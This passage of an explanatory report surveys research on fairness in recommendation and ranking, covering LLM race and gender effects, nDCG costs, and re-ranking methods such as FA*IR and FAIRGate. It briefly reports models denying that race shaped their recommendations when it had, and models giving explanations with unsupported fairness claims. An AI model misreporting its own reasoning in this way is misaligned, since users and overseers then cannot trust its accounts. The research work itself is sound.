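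Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, based an experiment on this distinction. They sent seven models about 120,000 requests for recommendations of universities or city neighbourhoods. In some requests, the user stated their race, for example "keep in mind, I am Black". In others, the user revealed it indirectly, through dialect or by mentioning an activity or organisation associated with a racial group. The researchers assumed that users who stated their race wanted it considered, and thought an indirect clue should make little difference to the recommendations.

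They then looked up the share of people of the user's race at each recommended place. Explicit statements of race had the largest effect, as intended. But mentioning an activity or organisation associated with a race also shifted the recommendations consistently, while dialect had a small effect that was only sometimes significant. Someone of any race who plays basketball could therefore get different university suggestions because the model associates the sport with Black users.

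Adapting recommendations to users can narrow their options, even when they want the adaptation. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that were home to only 7.8 per cent of the Black population of the three cities tested, compared with over 50 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models adapted to the user, but Llama recommended far fewer places.

The researchers also asked the models whether race had influenced their answers. When users revealed no identity, the universities GPT-4o recommended had an average of 9.4 per cent Black students. For Black users, the average was 28.3 per cent when the model acknowledged using race and 11.1 per cent when it denied doing so. The 1.7-point difference between the denials and the no-identity average is small but statistically significant, and every model showed the same pattern for users who weren't White. Users can't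 rely on a model's own account here or in the résumé decisions, where the reasons given never mentioned race or gender.

### The neutral list is a reference too

Similarity scores use the list made without any hint as the standard, but that list may already favour one group. Kantharuban and colleagues found that White users got nearly the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, whereas other users had to reveal theirs to get recommendations that reflected it. This is partly because White people are a large share of the population at many American universities, so even a random selection would resemble them more.

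*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar finding for gender, from essays a model wrote about people's careers. With a deliberately biased prompt, 93.5 per cent of the essays about women gave them stereotypically female occupations. With a neutral prompt, most of the gender difference disappeared, but only because the model described both women and men in terms the study classes as stereotypically male. If the neutral job list also leans towards stereotypically male jobs, an instruction that brings women's lists closer to it gives women the jobs the model would suggest to men, which may be what the physicist wants but isn't neutral.

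The direction of a difference also matters, and similarity scores don't show it. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) measured it directly in advice on career negotiations. Four leading models recommended lower salary targets to women than to men. They also gave more priority to flexibility, caregiving and well-being for women, and to pay, mobility and advancement for men. A woman who had asked for flexible hours might welcome some of that advice, but a lower salary target for the same candidate is hard to defend as personalisation.

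A test of job recommendations could measure direction by applying exposure shares to the jobs. Suppose the lists for "her" and "him" contain the same ten jobs, five of them well paid. If the well-paid jobs fill the first five places for "him" and the last five for "her", the logarithmic weight gives them 65 per cent of the exposure on his list and 35 per cent on hers. The Jaccard overlap between the two lists is still 1, because it ignores order. A fairness instruction that closed this exposure gap would change which jobs a woman is likely to read about first, without adding any jobs to her list.

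## What redistribution costs and how algorithms compare

If an instruction takes a woman from fifth place on a list of speakers to first, four men each move down a place. Whether the programme suffers depends on how good the speakers are. Ranking researchers usually measure this with nDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. It adds up the relevance of the people on the list, weights each place as the exposure share does, and divides by the best total possible:

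DCG@k = sum of rel(r) / log₂(r + 1) over places 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible list)

Here rel(r) is the relevance of the person at rank r. A score of 1 means that no other list would have done better.

### The same move at two prices

Suppose the four men have relevance scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, and the woman starts in fifth place. Moving her to first raises her exposure share from 13.1 to 33.9 per cent, whatever her own score is. The cost depends on that score:

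| Woman's relevance | nDCG with her fifth | nDCG with her first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1 | 0.992 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.848 |

The same gain in exposure lowers nDCG by less than 1 per cent when the candidates are nearly equal and by 15 per cent when the gap between them is large.

The loss also depends on where the relevance scale starts. Subtracting 0.80 from all five scores in the first row keeps the gaps between the speakers the same but lowers nDCG after the move to 0.918. Losses from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers scored relevance the same way.

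Gaps in real relevance scores can be small. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) reports the scores that the freelancing site TaskRabbit gave to three sets of ten workers. In one set, the three women ranked in the last three places, with scores of about 0.68 to 0.69, while the men's scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.78. Moving the women to places 2, 4 and 6 raises their share of exposure from 19.9 to 31.2 per cent and lowers nDCG by 0.7 per cent.

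### When the relevance scores are unfair

These losses are real only if the scores are right. Suppose the woman with a score of 0.86 deserves 0.91 because her raters undervalued her work. Putting her first lowers nDCG from 1 to 0.992 when it is calculated from the faulty scores, but raises it from 0.996 to 1 when it is calculated from the correct ones. If her score were 0.30, the raters would have to be wrong by about 0.6 for putting her first to improve the ranking.

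The choice of what to score matters too. In the survey *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike and colleagues describe eight invented college applicants, four of them women. Ranking them by predicted success in science, mathematics and economics puts one woman in the top four, and adding a second lowers nDCG by about 4 per cent. Ranking them by predicted success in the humanities puts at least three women in the top four without any intervention.

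A fall in nDCG can therefore mean either a worse list or a corrected error. To tell which, a researcher needs evidence other than the scores, such as how audiences rated the talks.

### What a fairness instruction cost in one test

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues also measured relevance, using nDCG, when they tested a fixed fairness instruction on Llama 3 8B. Compared with the neutral prompt, the instruction lowered nDCG from 0.466 to 0.456 on MovieLens and raised it from 0.448 to 0.458 on Amazon reviews, a change of about 2 per cent in each case.

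That loss is small, but the instruction also did little to stop a user's stated identity from changing the list. An instruction that barely changes a ranking can't make it much worse, so a small loss is encouraging only if the researcher has also shown a gain.

When a model names people from memory, the main drawback of redistribution is lower factuality. nDCG is less useful there. When Llama had to name films without a list of candidates, it scored only 0.035, and 0.030 with the fairness instruction. Both scores are so low that the difference is a poor measure of how much redistribution reduces recommendation quality.

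### People the search never supplied

In many systems, a retrieval program first selects a small pool of candidates from a large collection, and a model then ranks them. An instruction to the model can't help anyone the retrieval program left out.

Suppose a search for physicists returns ten people, only one of them a woman. Even if she is ranked first, she gets only 22 per cent of the exposure, and every other woman in the field gets none. If the search returns two women, together they get at most 36 per cent.

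The film test avoided this problem because Miró López-Feliu and colleagues put the relevant films in every pool. They warn that if retrieval tends to miss items relevant to some groups, re-ranking can't correct it. nDCG can also hide the problem if researchers take the best possible list from the same pool, because a ranking can then score a perfect 1 even though the best speaker was never in the pool.

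An organiser can get round the limit by widening the search before asking for a ranking.

### More relevant rankings with the same exposure

*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) tested whether using language models to make search results more relevant also makes them fairer. Six models, three of which reasoned about relevance before ranking, reranked the top 500 results of searches for Wikipedia articles. The fairness score was the version of AWRF in which 1 is best. Its reference distribution combined the make-up of the relevant articles with world population figures.

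Here are the results for the top ten places with RankZephyr, one of the models that don't reason:

| Starting ranking | nDCG, before and after | AWRF, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, list of keywords | 0.247 → 0.567 | 0.338 → 0.333 |
| Keyword search, query rewritten as a phrase | 0.540 → 0.760 | 0.336 → 0.338 |
| Two search methods combined | 0.416 → 0.765 | 0.344 → 0.336 |
| Near-ideal ranking built from relevance labels | 0.886 → 0.972 | 0.352 → 0.353 |

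Relevance more than doubled in one case, while AWRF barely changed. AWRF also barely changed for the other five models, with or without reasoning. Samuel and colleagues point out that training had rewarded the models only for relevance, and that articles often don't mention details such as geography.

The stability of AWRF is weaker evidence than it looks. The statistical test treated differences of up to 0.05 as equivalent, even though all the scores lay within 0.02 of one another. The overall score also combines eight attributes, including gender, occupation and popularity. Ten articles can cover only a few of the possible combinations, which may be why the score is low and barely changes.

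The results for gender alone suggest that fairness declines slightly after reranking. Samuel and colleagues report these results as AWRF multiplied by nDCG, so a more relevant ranking scores higher even if it is no fairer. Dividing by nDCG gives an approximate gender AWRF of 0.98 for the near-ideal starting ranking, 0.94 after reranking by the reasoning model Rank1, and 0.90 after reranking by MonoT5, which doesn't reason.

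All the prompts were neutral, so the study shows how these models affect exposure without a fairness instruction. Repeating it with a one-sentence instruction to be fair would show whether that changes AWRF and how much, if at all, it lowers nDCG.

### Re-ranking with a guaranteed minimum

A program can also enforce a minimum directly. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, present an algorithm of that name, which re-ranks scored candidates in four steps:

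1. The user sets a minimum share p for the protected group and a significance level, such as 10 per cent.
2. For each place, the algorithm works out the smallest number of group members that a lottery with share p would plausibly have produced by then.
3. It sorts the group's members and everyone else into two queues by relevance.
4. It fills the list from the top. If the next place would leave the group below its minimum, it takes the group's best remaining member. Otherwise, it takes the best remaining person from either queue.

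The guarantee is weaker than p suggests. With p = 0.3, the share of women in the organiser's pool, a list of ten needs only one woman in the first seven places. The original list (women at 5 and 9) and the instructed list (women at 7 to 10) therefore both pass unchanged.

With p = 0.5, the list needs one woman by fourth place, two by seventh and three by ninth, before a correction for repeated testing that loosens these minimums. If the original list is in order of relevance, FA\*IR moves its two women to fourth and seventh place, adds a third in ninth and drops the man in tenth. Women's share of exposure rises only from 15.1 to 23.4 per cent, because the algorithm prevents shortfalls too large to be likely by chance and doesn't aim for equal exposure. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues keep the same re-ranking steps but use their test for finite pools.

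Zehlike and colleagues measure the harm to the worst-affected individual, using the largest gap in score between someone and a less qualified person ranked above them. This can identify who lost out, such as the man who lost tenth place, whereas nDCG would combine his loss into a single score for the whole list.

LinkedIn tested a similar method on a much larger scale. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) reports a three-week experiment with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results. The algorithm kept each gender's share of the top results close to its share of the people who matched the search. The proportion of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 per cent. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly.

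This is better evidence of whether redistribution harms recommendations than a small change in nDCG is, because it records what recruiters did. But the paper reports total messages and doesn't show whether women received more of them.

### Half the places without half the exposure

*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) applied re-ranking to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents found by a search. The documents were 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of women and half of men, from 48 fields. For each question, such as who would be a good role model in a field, a ranker chose five biographies from 50 candidates, and GPT-4o-mini named people from those five.

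Tikoo compared four rankers:

- The standard ranker sorted biographies by similarity to the question.
- The stochastic ranker drew the order at random but gave more relevant biographies a better chance of a high place.
- The forced-exposure ranker aimed to give women about half of the places.
- The representative stochastic ranker tracked women's exposure share while building the list. It raised or lowered their chance of the next place to bring that share towards 50 per cent, and chose only women if it would otherwise run out of places.

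| Ranker | Women's exposure share | Women among people cited | Correctly cited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative stochastic | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Random ordering alone did not help women, because the draw still followed the relevance scores. Requiring a set number of women helped, but their exposure remained far below half. For example, two women in the last two of five places have 40 per cent of the places but only 28 per cent of the exposure under the logarithmic weight.

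Only the ranker that tracked exposure reached parity, and its share of correctly cited answers was 25.5 points lower than the standard ranker's. Tikoo attributes this drop to the ranker promoting less relevant biographies. But the last column measures correct citation, not relevance, so it can't be compared with a loss of nDCG. The experiment also used only one language model and four question templates, so the drop may be different with other models or questions.

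### Checking a list before delivering it

Jain, Ayiku and Fletcher (2026), in *FAIRGate*, combine a language model with fixed rules. They tested the system on films, using 1,000 MovieLens users:

1. An ordinary recommender scores 100 films for a user.
2. A program measures the list, including how much exposure goes to less popular films and to each genre.
3. Llama 3.1 8B chooses from five fixed policies, such as adding less popular films or limiting a dominant genre, and proposes changes.
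4. A program carries out the changes and checks the result. Relevance may fall by no more than a set fraction ε: (U(old list) − U(new list)) / U(old list) ≤ ε.
5. The system delivers the list, relaxes a less important policy, or abstains.

| Method | nDCG | Coverage of less popular films | Chosen policy met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 0.0225 | 0.106 | – |
| One fixed re-ranking rule | 0.0221 | 0.116 | – |
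| FAIRGate, policies in fixed order | 0.0236 | 0.117 | 9.1% |
| FAIRGate, model chooses policy | 0.0233 | 0.128 | 60.7% |

The model's choice of policy raised coverage by more than a fifth with no apparent loss of relevance. However, the relevance test had only one correct film per user. The ordinary recommender found it for 53 of the 1,000 users and FAIRGate found it for 56, a difference too small to show that the method doesn't reduce relevance.

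The check was also less strict than its name suggests. The validator rejected only 1.7 per cent of the proposed changes, and the system never abstained, although 39 per cent of the final lists did not meet the policy the model had chosen.

Jain and colleagues also compared two ways of having the language model explain a list. When it explained the list freely, every explanation contained unsupported claims about fairness. Restricting it to the record of checks and changes reduced the share of unsupported claims to 9.6 per cent.

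### What an instruction can do that an algorithm can't

All these methods need access that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have. Someone must be able to get the candidate pool and relevance scores, then change the order before the user sees it. Editing a model's internal representations requires even deeper access.

FA\*IR, LinkedIn's method and Tikoo's two exposure-aware rankers also need each person's group as input. Platforms that lack this information have to infer it. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) studies this problem using another of LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithms. FAIRGate used genres and popularity, which are easier to obtain than someone's gender.

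An organiser can add an instruction in seconds, without having to label anyone by group. The instruction can also target something no database records, such as which physicists haven't spoken at a large meeting before. And when a model names people from memory, an instruction can bring in new people, whereas re-ranking can only reorder the people already listed.

An instruction does not guarantee equal exposure. Even a model that follows "name five women and five men" exactly can give the women anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent of the exposure, depending on where they appear in the list. An instruction to alternate women and men, if followed, would narrow this to 44.5 per cent when a man comes first and 55.5 per cent when a woman does. The organiser can check the order by eye and ask again if it is wrong, which is a manual version of FAIRGate's check. Studies still need to test whether models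 follow such an instruction reliably and which women they choose.

### From a high place to being chosen

More exposure helps someone only if people act on it. Sühr and colleagues tested this with 1,079 online participants who played employers. For each of three jobs, a participant saw ten workers, three women and seven men, on one page and chose four in order of preference. The workers appeared in TaskRabbit's order, a random order, or a fair order with women in places 2, 4 and 6.

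The table shows women's share of the choices.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: fair | All four: TaskRabbit | All four: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

The fair order raised women's share of first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four choices by only 2.5 to 5. It mostly moved women higher in the order of people chosen, which would matter a great deal to an organiser who can afford only one speaker. Random order achieved more than half of the gain in first choices without using anyone's gender.

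The effect also depended on the workers' profiles. For moving assistance, women's share of all four choices rose from 11.9 to 21.6 per cent in the set where women and men had similar records. In a set where most of the men had completed far more jobs, it rose only from 16.5 to 18.4 per cent. In the remaining set, where women had strong records, participants already chose them often, and the fair order slightly lowered their share for event staffing, from 49.2 to 46.9 per cent.

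Employers' preferences also remained. The researchers swapped the genders on the profiles, so that the minority was three men with the same records and positions in the order as the women had. In the set with the large difference in experience, these men received 23.3 per cent of the choices for moving assistance under the fair order, compared with 18.4 per cent for the women.

The participants were not hiring anyone. The researchers had told them that the algorithm considered how likely each worker was to be hired and do the job well, so a high rank served as a recommendation as well as attracting attention. An organiser who has asked for a balanced list may trust its order less, which could weaken the effect.

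### Who gets viewed, clicked and contacted

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) followed real recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each of 58,765 jobs, a recommender suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through these candidates or skip them before searching the CV database themselves. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and genders.

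The study divides women's chance of reaching each stage by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances and a lower ratio means women are under-represented.

| Stage | Skipped recommendations | Looked at recommendations first |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended (top places) | – | 0.71 |
| Viewed | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Clicked | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Contacted | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Women's disadvantage shrank between being viewed and being contacted, so measuring only the recommended list would have overestimated the gap in contacts. Among candidates whom recruiters found in their own searches after looking at the recommendations, the ratio for contacts reached 0.88.

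Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining recruiters with the recommender gave the fairest result. But recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the job's difficulty and sector, so the two columns cover different kinds of job. Kaya and Bogers also suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, which would have been hard to do directly with names and photos hidden.

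The ratios compare women and men across all available CVs, not only those suited to each job. If many vacancies are for electricians, women will receive fewer contacts even when recruiters treat qualified candidates equally. Comparing candidates within a job category reduces this problem, but the ratio for electricians was still 0.59. For medical secretaries it was 2.43, so women were more likely than men to be contacted.

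This study used no fairness instruction and did not re-rank the recommendations. It shows that exposure and contact can differ, but not how much more contact greater exposure would bring. Contacting women more equally didn't appear to reduce candidates' interest. A job's gender ratio had a slight positive correlation (0.067) with its share of positive replies. Jobindex doesn't know which candidates the companies hired.
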